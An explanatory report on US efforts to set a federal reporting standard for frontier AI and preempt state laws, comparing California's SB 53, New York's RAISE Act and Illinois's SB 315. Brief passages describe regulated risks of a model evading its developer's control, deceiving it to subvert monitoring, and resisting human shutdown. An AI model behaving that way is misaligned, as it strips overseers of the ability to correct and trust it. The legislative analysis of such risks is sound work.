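# Federal reporting standards for frontier AI and the preemption of state laws

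## What a reporting standard and preemption are

A federal reporting standard for frontier AI would be a national rule on what developers of the most powerful AI models must disclose about them, to whom and when. The United States does not have one, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents, according to Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard*. Illinois legislators also passed a frontier-model bill in 2026. Most of the federal proposals would replace state laws like these with a national rule. The displacement of state law by federal law is called preemption, and the main dispute is now over how much of it a reporting standard should carry.

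The main laws and bills define a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, and a model's training computation is the total number of operations performed while building it. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach the threshold, so a developer running ten thousand of them continuously would need about four months. The threshold is practical because a developer can count operations before anyone has tested what the model can do, but the count does not measure how dangerous the model is.

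Training produces a very large set of numbers called the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the restrictions the developer built around it. Theft of weights is therefore one of the incidents that developers must report under frontier AI laws.

### Disclosure, audit and safety

Laws on frontier models can impose quite different duties, and the word "transparency" tends to blur them.

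A disclosure duty requires a developer to give information to the public or the government. One example is Utah's HB 286, a 2026 bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill covered developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations and put its heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. These large developers would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. A pure disclosure duty requires a developer to publish its plan but sets no standard for the plan's quality, so a company can comply by publishing a thin one.

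An audit duty requires an outsider to check the developer. The FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill, would require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey of pending bills by the law firm Crowell & Moring. An audit gives readers of a safety plan some reason to believe it, but how much depends on what the auditor compares the company's conduct with. An auditor who uses only the company's own plan will pass a developer that keeps weak promises.

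A safety obligation would require a developer to keep a model below a stated level of risk, whatever the developer has published. One example would be a rule against releasing any model that, in testing, gave an untrained person usable help with a biological weapon. The current bills contain few such rules. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would bar the release of systems with certain abilities, such as the ability to keep operating when a human tries to shut them down. This is a limit on capability, which is related to a limit on risk but not the same. A narrower provision in the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil penalties that the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the bill's two lead sponsors, puts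 at up to $10 million per violation per day. But the government would use this power case by case in an emergency, and the provision does not set a risk level in advance that every developer must stay under.

The distinction matters for preemption because a federal act can create one kind of duty and displace state duties of other kinds. Congress could require only disclosure while forbidding the states to impose duties of all three kinds. Developers would then have to publish documents, and no state or local legislature could require more than that.

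### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", overriding any conflicting state constitution or statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, sorts the Supreme Court's cases into express preemption, where a federal statute explicitly displaces state law, and implied preemption, which courts infer from the statute's structure and purpose. Implied preemption is divided into conflict preemption and field preemption.

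Federal car-safety law is an example of express preemption. While a federal standard for some aspect of a vehicle's performance is in effect, a state may have its own standard for that aspect only if the two are identical. How much state law a preemption clause displaces depends on its exact wording. The Supreme Court generally reads a ban on state "requirements" to include the common law, the judge-made rules under which injured people sue. But it read a ban on any state "law or regulation" in a boat-safety statute to cover only what legislatures and agencies enact, so lawsuits over unsafe boats could go on.

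Conflict preemption does not require a preemption clause. It arises when a company cannot comply with both federal and state law, or when the state law is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has found compliance impossible even when a company could have avoided breaking the law by taking its product off the market.

Field preemption, the broadest kind, bars states from legislating on a subject, even to add to the federal rules. It applies when federal regulation of the subject is pervasive enough or the federal interest in it is dominant enough. The Court has found it in fields including nuclear safety, alien registration and locomotive equipment.

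These categories overlap, and even a carefully drafted preemption clause may not settle which state laws are preempted. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), the Supreme Court held that the car-safety statute's preemption clause did not cover common-law suits against a manufacturer, partly because the statute also had a savings clause, a provision that lists what federal law does not displace. But the Court still held the suits preempted because they were an obstacle to the federal scheme. Courts sometimes favor state law instead, presuming that Congress does not mean to override the states' traditional powers over health and safety. The Supreme Court has applied that presumption inconsistently, and since a 2016 decision the lower courts have disagreed about whether it applies to express preemption clauses.

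Express clauses can also set either a ceiling or a floor. Ceiling preemption bars states from requiring more than federal law does. The car-safety clause works as a ceiling because it requires identical standards. Floor preemption displaces weaker state laws and leaves stronger ones in force. For example, the federal statute on electronic fund transfers overrides inconsistent state laws, but a state law does not count as inconsistent if it gives consumers greater protection.

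Suppose a federal act gave AI developers 15 days to report a safety incident and a state required a report within 72 hours. The state deadline would still apply if the federal standard were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling. If Congress wrote no preemption clause, the state deadline would probably survive, because a developer could satisfy both laws by reporting within 72 hours. To strike it down, a court would have to find that the shorter deadline interfered with a federal purpose.

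Federal agencies, like Congress, can preempt state law. In *City of New York v. FCC* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that the "Laws of the United States" in the Supremacy Clause include federal regulations as well as statutes, provided that an agency adopts them properly and with statutory authority. The leading case on the need for statutory authority is *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1986), a dispute about how telephone companies should write off the cost of their equipment. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had prescribed accounting methods and ruled that they overrode the states' methods, even where states were setting prices for calls within their own borders. It argued, among other things, that state rules would frustrate a federal policy of competition. The Court rejected this argument because the Communications Act expressly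 denied the FCC jurisdiction over service within a state. An agency can preempt state law only when it acts within the power that Congress has delegated to it. "An agency may not confer power upon itself," Justice Brennan wrote for the majority, and believing that preemption would serve federal policy well does not give an agency that power.

### From a moratorium to a federal rule

The first serious attempt at AI preemption was Section 43201(c) of the 2025 budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It would have stopped states and localities for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, and it contained no federal rule to replace those laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025. Supporters, including Senate Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, then failed to add preemption to the defense policy law for fiscal 2026, Roll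 Call reported.

The main complaint about the moratorium was that "you can't preempt something with nothing," as Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the center-right R Street Institute, told Roll Call. States had written rules, some against harms voters had already encountered, such as deepfakes. The moratorium would have suspended those rules without replacing them.

The objection also has a legal version. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, a law review article on the failed provision, argues that "preemption without substitution" risks becoming disguised deregulation, and that courts might well have been reluctant to uphold a statute that displaced state law in a field without regulating that field. Hung places the moratorium closest to field preemption, but this is open to doubt because its text explicitly told states what they could not enforce, which is usually classed as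 express preemption. Hung's argument from the anti-commandeering doctrine is stronger. Under that doctrine, Congress may not direct state legislatures in the service of federal policy, and a statute that sets no rule for private developers and addresses only the states comes close to violating it. No court had to decide the question because the provision never became law, and the political version of the objection shaped what came next.

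Pressure for preemption continued. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, and its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the savings estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. The bill count is more reliable, but it includes AI legislation of every kind, so it is a poor measure of the burden of the few state laws on frontier models.

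On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to sue over state AI laws and told the FCC to consider a reporting standard that would preempt state laws. The order also directed White House officials to draft a legislative proposal for a uniform federal policy, a tacit admission that a ban alone would not pass. The administration also pressured states directly. In February 2026 a White House office wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill. The bill, which had cleared a House committee without dissent, died in the Senate.

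The White House published its legislative framework on 20 March 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), it sought a "minimally burdensome national standard". The first detailed House text with a similar approach came on 4 June, when Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) led with the ban on state laws, which would last three years instead of the ten proposed earlier. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft also includes transparency and incident-reporting duties for frontier developers, protection for whistleblowers, and a system of independent verification.

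So the June draft did offer something in exchange for state law, but 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter on 16 June opposing its three-year freeze. They warned that technology companies would use the freeze in court to strike down state measures. If preemption is justified by a federal replacement, it is hard to justify displacing state laws on subjects the replacement does not cover. The sponsors moved some way towards accepting this. According to a later release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, they had narrowed the preemption to the catastrophic-risk issues the bill addresses by the time they introduced the frontier-model part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), records that the House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce and Science committees the same day.

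The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 then gave Democrats control of both chambers of the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. From January, Democrats will chair the committees and choose which bills reach the floor, so a preemption bill that most of them dislike has little chance of a vote. They still cannot make law alone, because Trump can veto their bills and an override takes two thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. Most bills also need 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster. The FRONTIER Act lapses when the current Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Democrats also took six governorships and won full control of six more state governments, and Lau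 and colleagues think that states may move faster than Congress.

Trahan began to adapt the bill within weeks. On 19 November she released a summary of a new version that would replace the July clause with floor preemption. She said in her announcement, carried by the Targeted News Service, that the full text was still to come. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Politico reported that she might go ahead without him.

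Congress had made no progress by early December. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on a 1 December debate in Washington at which none of the three speakers argued for a bare ban on state laws. Matt Schruers, who heads the CCIA, said that preemption "for its own sake" was not the objective and asked for a harmonized national approach. Fiefia wanted the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and the states to handle child safety, deepfakes and fraud. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and let ordinary conflict preemption resolve direct conflicts, which would make a broad preemption clause unnecessary.

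## What California, New York and Illinois require developers to disclose

Three states have enacted laws aimed specifically at frontier models. California was first with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. He described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. As of early December 2026, only the California law is in force. The other two take effect on 1 January 2027, though the Illinois duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor begin a year later.

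### The definitions the laws share

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) was the model for the other two laws. It sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations, counting any later training that the developer applies to an existing model. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. The heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in combined revenue with their affiliates in the previous calendar year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same two thresholds.

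All three laws also define catastrophic risk in the same way. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
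- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage, and the laws exclude risks from information that is available elsewhere in similar form. These definitions do not cover discrimination by a hiring system or harm to a single child from a chatbot, however serious.

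Developers must report "critical safety incidents", a term that is narrower than it sounds. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury, so under these laws a company would not have to report even a foreign intelligence service copying its weights until someone was hurt as a result. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized also counts, including property damage of more than $1 billion in which nobody is hurt. The only incident a developer must report before any harm has occurred is a model deceiving it to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must have happened outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer makes that judgment first, since nobody else is likely to know about the incident.

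The table sets out the main duties in the enacted texts.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds; only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York; exemption for academic research at the state's universities | Same thresholds |
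| What developers must publish | Large developers: a frontier AI framework. All frontier developers: a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, to which large developers add summaries of risk assessments | Same documents; framework must go into detail | Same documents; risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred; same 24-hour rule | 72 hours after having reason to believe that an incident occurred; same 24-hour rule |
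| Reports on internal use | Large developers: summary of risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Same, but the state office must agree to another schedule | Same, but the state agency must agree to another schedule |
| Audits | None | None | Large developers: independent audit every year |
| Whistleblower protection | For employees who handle safety risks; large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel | None in the act | As in California, plus a ban on retaliation against any employee who reports a violation in good faith |
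| Registration | None | Large developers: every two years, with a share of the office's costs | Large developers: every year, with a share of the agency's costs |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for registration failures | Same as New York |
| Enforcing office | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general sues | New office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports; attorney general sues | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general receive reports; attorney general sues |
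| Date of effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

### What the public learns and what only the state learns

A frontier AI framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds a developer uses to decide that a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, the safeguards it applies in response, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased weights, and its handling of risks from models that its own staff use. The list is the same in all three states, but California and Illinois require the developer to say how it "approaches" these subjects, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. New York's wording might support a demand for more specifics.

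A developer publishes the transparency report when it releases a model. For a smaller frontier developer, the report contains only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Most of this could go on an ordinary product page. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They can put all of this in a system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model.

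A developer must produce a transparency report only when it makes a model available to third parties. But a model could cause harm before release, for example by evading oversight while it writes code for the company's engineers. To address this, the laws require large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, and all three states also exempt incident reports from their public records laws.

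The public will instead get annual state reports with anonymized, aggregated information about incidents. California's are due from 1 January 2027, New York's from 2028 and Illinois's from 2029. Because the laws cover so few companies, the offices may have to leave out much of the detail to keep a report anonymous. Developers may also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

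### The duty to follow one's own framework

Most of these duties only require developers to disclose information, but the framework duty also requires them to do what their framework says. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework, and in all three states a developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty. Suppose a company promises in its framework that outside experts will test the safeguards on any model able to help with biological weapons before the company releases it. Releasing such a model without the test would be illegal, although the same release would be legal for a competitor that had made no such promise in its framework.

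The laws regulate conduct through rules that each company writes for itself. They require a developer to have thresholds and describe how it applies safeguards, but they do not set the thresholds or specify how effective the safeguards must be. A developer can also loosen its framework without anyone's permission, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

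This gives companies an incentive to make vague promises, which are harder to break than precise ones and so less likely to lead to penalties. The statutes offer some protection against empty frameworks because they define a framework as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". An attorney general could argue that a document with no real safeguards does not meet that definition. But the argument would work best in an extreme case, and it would give a court little basis for ruling that a developer's bioweapons threshold is too high.

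The California Legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". Requiring publication has some value even if the frameworks do not improve, because a company can no longer quietly drop its commitments, and one that never made any must now publish something.

Frontier developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers, in addition, may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. The rule is not limited to the required documents, so it seems to cover blog posts and interviews. It does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

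Enforcement is fairly weak. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the biggest developers. The penalty clauses in all three laws also apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report incidents, but these laws set no fine for failing to do so.

### Audits, whistleblowers and registration

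An attorney general would struggle to sue a developer for breaking its framework without knowing what happened inside the company. Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires regular outside audits. Starting in 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large if that is later, a developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, although the developer can require the auditor to read them on the premises and restrict note-taking.

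The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The Illinois General Assembly tied the audit to compliance with the act's section on frameworks, so the auditor still judges the company mainly against its own framework. An auditor could catch a developer that skipped a promised test, but probably wouldn't flag a poor test that the developer ran as promised.

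California relies more on employees. Its whistleblower rules protect staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who used it and quarterly reports to officers and directors.

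California's AI whistleblower rules do not cover engineers or other staff who have no safety responsibilities, but the state's general whistleblower law does. Illinois copied most of these rules and also amended its general Whistleblower Act to bar employers from retaliating against any employee who discloses a violation of SB 315 in good faith. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, so employees there rely on the state's general labor law.

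New York and Illinois, unlike California, require large developers to file a statement of their ownership, offices and contacts before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state. This requirement is a little like a license, except that neither statute expressly lets the state reject a filing because a model is dangerous. The filings identify whom to contact at each developer and which developers share the cost of running the responsible state office.

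### What New York removed from the RAISE Act

New York nearly enacted a substantive safety obligation. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025) explains. A developer could have broken that rule even if it had followed its own safety protocol exactly. A court would have had to judge the risk itself, whereas under the final text it need only decide whether the company did what it had said it would do.

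In a memorandum accompanying her signature, Hochul wrote that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed on the condition that lawmakers would amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act does not ban unreasonable risk.

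Her objection has some merit. Courts routinely apply standards of reasonableness in negligence cases, but they can usually rely on industry custom, expert consensus and earlier verdicts. They would have much less guidance in deciding how likely a model must be to help a bioterrorist before releasing it is unreasonable. New York could have addressed the vagueness by writing a more specific safety rule. Instead, it dropped the rule and left each developer to supply the specifics in its framework.

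The amendments also changed which models the law covers. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that the earlier version covered models above 10^26 operations only if the computation cost more than $100 million. That version also covered models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's output to give it similar abilities, if the computation cost more than $5 million. The final act has neither provision. It therefore covers more models above 10^26 operations, particularly as computation gets cheaper, but leaves out distilled models below that threshold, which can have many of a frontier model's abilities while using far less computation.

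Earlier drafts also included third-party audits and whistleblower protection. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final act has neither and sets lower fines than the original proposal. The act keeps the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and lets the new state office add reporting requirements by rule, without a new statute. Illinois later enacted both audits and whistleblower protection. None of the three states has a general rule against releasing a dangerous model.

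### Two other California disclosure laws

Federal drafters have also named two California laws that have little to do with catastrophic risk. One of them, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) to post documentation about their training data. It covers systems released to Californians since the start of 2022. Developers had to post the documentation by 1 January 2026, and must do so again before each new release or substantial modification. The documentation must include whether the data contains copyrighted material, which is one reason authors and artists care about the law. AB 2013 has no 10^26 threshold, so it also covers developers whose models are far too small to fall under SB 53.

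SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, requires providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to help people identify content those systems produce. Providers must embed hidden markers in images, video and audio, let users add a visible label, and offer a free tool for checking whether content came from their system. Newsom signed a further bill on the subject, AB 853, in October 2025 (Center Forward, 2026). Neither AB 2013 nor SB 942 duplicates anything in the New York and Illinois frontier laws.

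### Whether the states have created a costly patchwork

The usual argument for preemption is that companies face a patchwork of state rules, each slightly different and expensive to follow. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, wrote that the Illinois act adds to "an emerging patchwork" of state-specific AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a core template shared by all three states' laws. Both readings can be right if the patchwork consists mostly of other AI laws, which seems to be the case judging by the numbers.

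The most prominent cost figure is an estimate by the CCIA, a trade group, of about $600 billion in federal savings through 2035. The CCIA counted 131 state AI laws for 2025. Only two of them (about 1.5%), SB 53 and the original RAISE Act, could have been comprehensive frontier laws, because Illinois, the third state to pass one, did so in 2026.

The $600 billion cannot be mainly the cost of frontier reporting either. Over ten years, it comes to about $60 billion a year. If ten large developers were covered, each would have to spend $6 billion a year on frameworks, reports and audits, even if every dollar of that came out of the federal budget. An estimate that large must depend on a much wider body of state law, and on assumptions about how many laws states would pass without preemption and how much those laws would raise the price of AI or slow its use. The association's assumptions could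 be right about state AI law in general and still provide almost no evidence about these three statutes.

Counts of state AI bills vary with what each source treats as an AI law. Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) cites a Stanford University figure of 150 AI-related bills passed in 2025, and says that statehouses were considering more than 1,500 in 2026. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus?* responds to the claim that state laws form a patchwork by reviewing 276 enacted bills. These include rules for frontier developers, laws against using AI to make child sexual abuse material, and state budgets that fund AI research, which don't add to developers' compliance costs.

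Much of the recent growth in state AI law is in areas that frontier reporting does not cover. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) found that companion chatbots were the most active area of state AI regulation in 2026. Six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control enacted laws on them or something similar. SB 53 was one of more than a dozen AI laws that California enacted in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). A company that sells chatbots, hiring software and medical tools in every state may well face a patchwork of laws, but a federal standard for frontier reporting would do little to change that unless its preemption clause extended well beyond frontier reporting.

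Complying with one of the three frontier laws does not appear to make it harder to comply with another. No duty in any of the three forbids what another requires, so a developer can satisfy them all by following the strictest rule on each point. It can write one framework with the detail New York requires, publish one transparency report per model with machine-readable summaries, report every incident within 72 hours, and hire one auditor a year. All three states also let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following federal rules that the state accepts as equivalent.

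Some differences remain. A developer has to send similar reports to three states, register in two of them and help pay for two regulators. The incident deadlines differ in both length and starting point. California's starts when a developer discovers an incident, while the other two can start once it has good reason to believe that one occurred. A company that needs ten days to confirm a suspected incident could miss the deadline in New York and Illinois and still have 15 days left in California. It will need procedures for escalating suspicions quickly, but that is a modest burden for companies of this size, and a state would want to hear about these incidents early.

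The annual audit is probably the largest added expense, but it isn't a cost of having several states make the rules, which is what the word "patchwork" is supposed to describe. If Congress copied the Illinois duties into federal law and displaced the state versions, developers would save the cost of duplicate filings and registrations but still pay for an audit. If it copied California's duties instead, they would also avoid the audit and gain 12 more days to report most incidents, but those extra savings would come from having a weaker rule.

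Capitol News Illinois reported the argument that the three laws create a de facto national standard. In a similar vein, the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes them as an apparently coordinated set that creates "a coherent compliance regime", with Illinois adding audits to the other two states' requirements. A developer is unlikely to write separate safety frameworks for Illinois and Texas, so people in states without a frontier law get much of the benefit. Critics can fairly object that three legislatures are then setting policy for voters who did not elect them. That objection is about who makes the rules, so it would apply even if the three laws were identical.

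The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies most affected by Illinois's SB 315, both supported the bill. It passed the Illinois House unanimously and the Senate with five votes against, all Republican. The companies' support is some evidence that they can manage the cost of complying, though large, established companies can absorb that cost more easily than a new competitor can. The law partly addresses this concern by exempting companies with revenue below $500 million from the audit and framework duties.

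Even states that want to regulate AI accept some of the case for uniformity. Illinois made regulating frontier models an exclusive state power, which stops its cities from writing their own rules. Davis Wright Tremaine lists this among the law's distinctive features, but California's SB 53 has a narrower version that overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Both legislatures decided that the drawbacks of local variation outweighed its benefits. Supporters of federal preemption make the same argument about state laws, although Illinois and California put their own rules in place of the local ones they displaced.

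The argument that state laws form a patchwork is stronger as a prediction. New York's office can add reporting requirements by regulation. Starting in January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer, so the states' common thresholds could diverge if California's legislature acts and the others do not. More states could also pass frontier laws with different requirements. So far, though, state laws have mostly become more alike. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) that runs through June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had made little progress while modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law. New York's amendments fit that pattern, since they brought the RAISE Act closer to California's law and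 removed its only rule on which models were too dangerous to release.

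## Whether a federal agency can set the standard without Congress

After the Senate voted down the moratorium on state AI laws, the Trump administration turned to federal agencies, mainly through Executive Order 14365. An executive order directs the executive branch and binds a state only if the Constitution or a statute gives it that force, so a president cannot cancel a state law simply by signing one. The order therefore assigns the work to agencies, chiefly the FCC, which regulates communications by wire and radio, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. These agencies can override state laws only if Congress has already given them the power to do so.

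### What the order requires

The FCC's task depends on an earlier step by the Commerce Department. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish an evaluation of state AI laws. The evaluation had to name the "onerous" laws that conflict with the order's policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework. At a minimum, it had to identify laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may compel companies to disclose information in a way that violates the Constitution.

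Within 90 days of that list's publication, the FCC chairman must open a proceeding to decide whether the agency should set a "Federal reporting and disclosure standard" for AI models and use it to override "conflicting" state laws. If Commerce had met its deadline, the FCC's deadline would have been 9 June 2026. The 90 days don't start until the list is published, but the order doesn't stop the chairman from acting sooner.

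The order does not specify which developers would report under the standard, what they would report, or whether the public would see the reports. It sets no computation threshold and refers to "AI models" in general, so the standard could cover a small company's image generator as well as a frontier model. The FCC could also hold the proceeding on a standard and decide not to adopt one.

The word "conflicting" is unclear too. In its ordinary legal sense, a state duty usually doesn't conflict with a federal one if developers can meet both, so most of California's SB 53 might survive. The administration probably wanted something closer to a ceiling on state requirements, since it complained in the order about 50 different regulatory regimes. But the FCC would have to write that ceiling into its rule and show that it had the power to impose it. The order's instruction not to propose preempting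 state laws on child safety or states' own use of AI applies only to the legislation White House officials were to draft for Congress, not to the FCC.

Commerce missed its deadline. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on 24 April that the department had neither completed nor announced the list. A White House official promised more progress in the coming weeks and months. As of early December 2026, there is no known record of the list or of an FCC proceeding on a reporting standard. An unannounced draft may exist, but a published list or an open proceeding would be hard to miss, because the order requires Commerce to publish the list and the FCC would normally open such a proceeding with a public notice and a call for comments.

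The day after Trump signed the order, FCC Chairman Brendan Carr posted that the FCC would begin the proceeding (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*). At the Consumer Electronics Show in January, he said the FCC had been told to open it within 90 days (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *CES2026*). Carr did not have to wait for Commerce, but he appears to have done so.

The order also puts pressure on states through lawsuits and funding. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and in April 2026 the department intervened in a federal suit against Colorado's original AI law, which banned algorithmic discrimination. According to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026), an agreed court order of 27 April stops Colorado's attorney general from enforcing that law or its 2026 replacement over any violation that occurs before the court rules on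 a preliminary injunction, or within 14 days afterwards. The court has not struck down either law. Executive Order 14365 also told Commerce to deny listed states part of their money from a $42.45 billion broadband program, namely the part meant for purposes other than building networks. Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026) reported that about $21 billion remained after the states had finished their construction plans, but that Commerce had still not issued guidance on those other uses by 30 September. The funding condition penalizes only the states on Commerce's list, which is still missing.

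### The FCC's earlier inquiry

The FCC had already asked about state AI laws in a matter separate from the proceeding in the executive order. On 30 September 2025, ten weeks before Trump signed the order, the FCC released a notice of inquiry on barriers to laying cable and fiber, known as wireline deployment. Most of the notice concerns how long cities take to issue permits and the fees they charge. In paragraph 53, the FCC asked whether state or local laws on uses of AI might be "prohibiting or effectively prohibiting" wireline telecommunications service. It did not propose a reporting standard for AI developers.

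A notice of inquiry only gathers comments, but the FCC used this one to assert that it could issue declaratory rulings on its own initiative. It also maintained that nothing in Section 253 of the Communications Act prevented it from declaring a whole category of state laws inconsistent with that section. Carr had cited Section 253 as a source of authority over state AI laws. The comments on paragraph 53 are therefore the best available guide to the arguments in a court fight over an FCC reporting standard, even though they answer a different question.

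*Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?*, an analysis by the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge, quotes Carr's brief legal argument that the FCC can step in under Section 253 if a state law prohibits the deployment of "modern infrastructure". At the electronics show, he argued on policy grounds that state legislatures had introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in a year and that a startup cannot hire 50 lawyers to launch a product. He compared the planned proceeding to the light regulation of the early internet.

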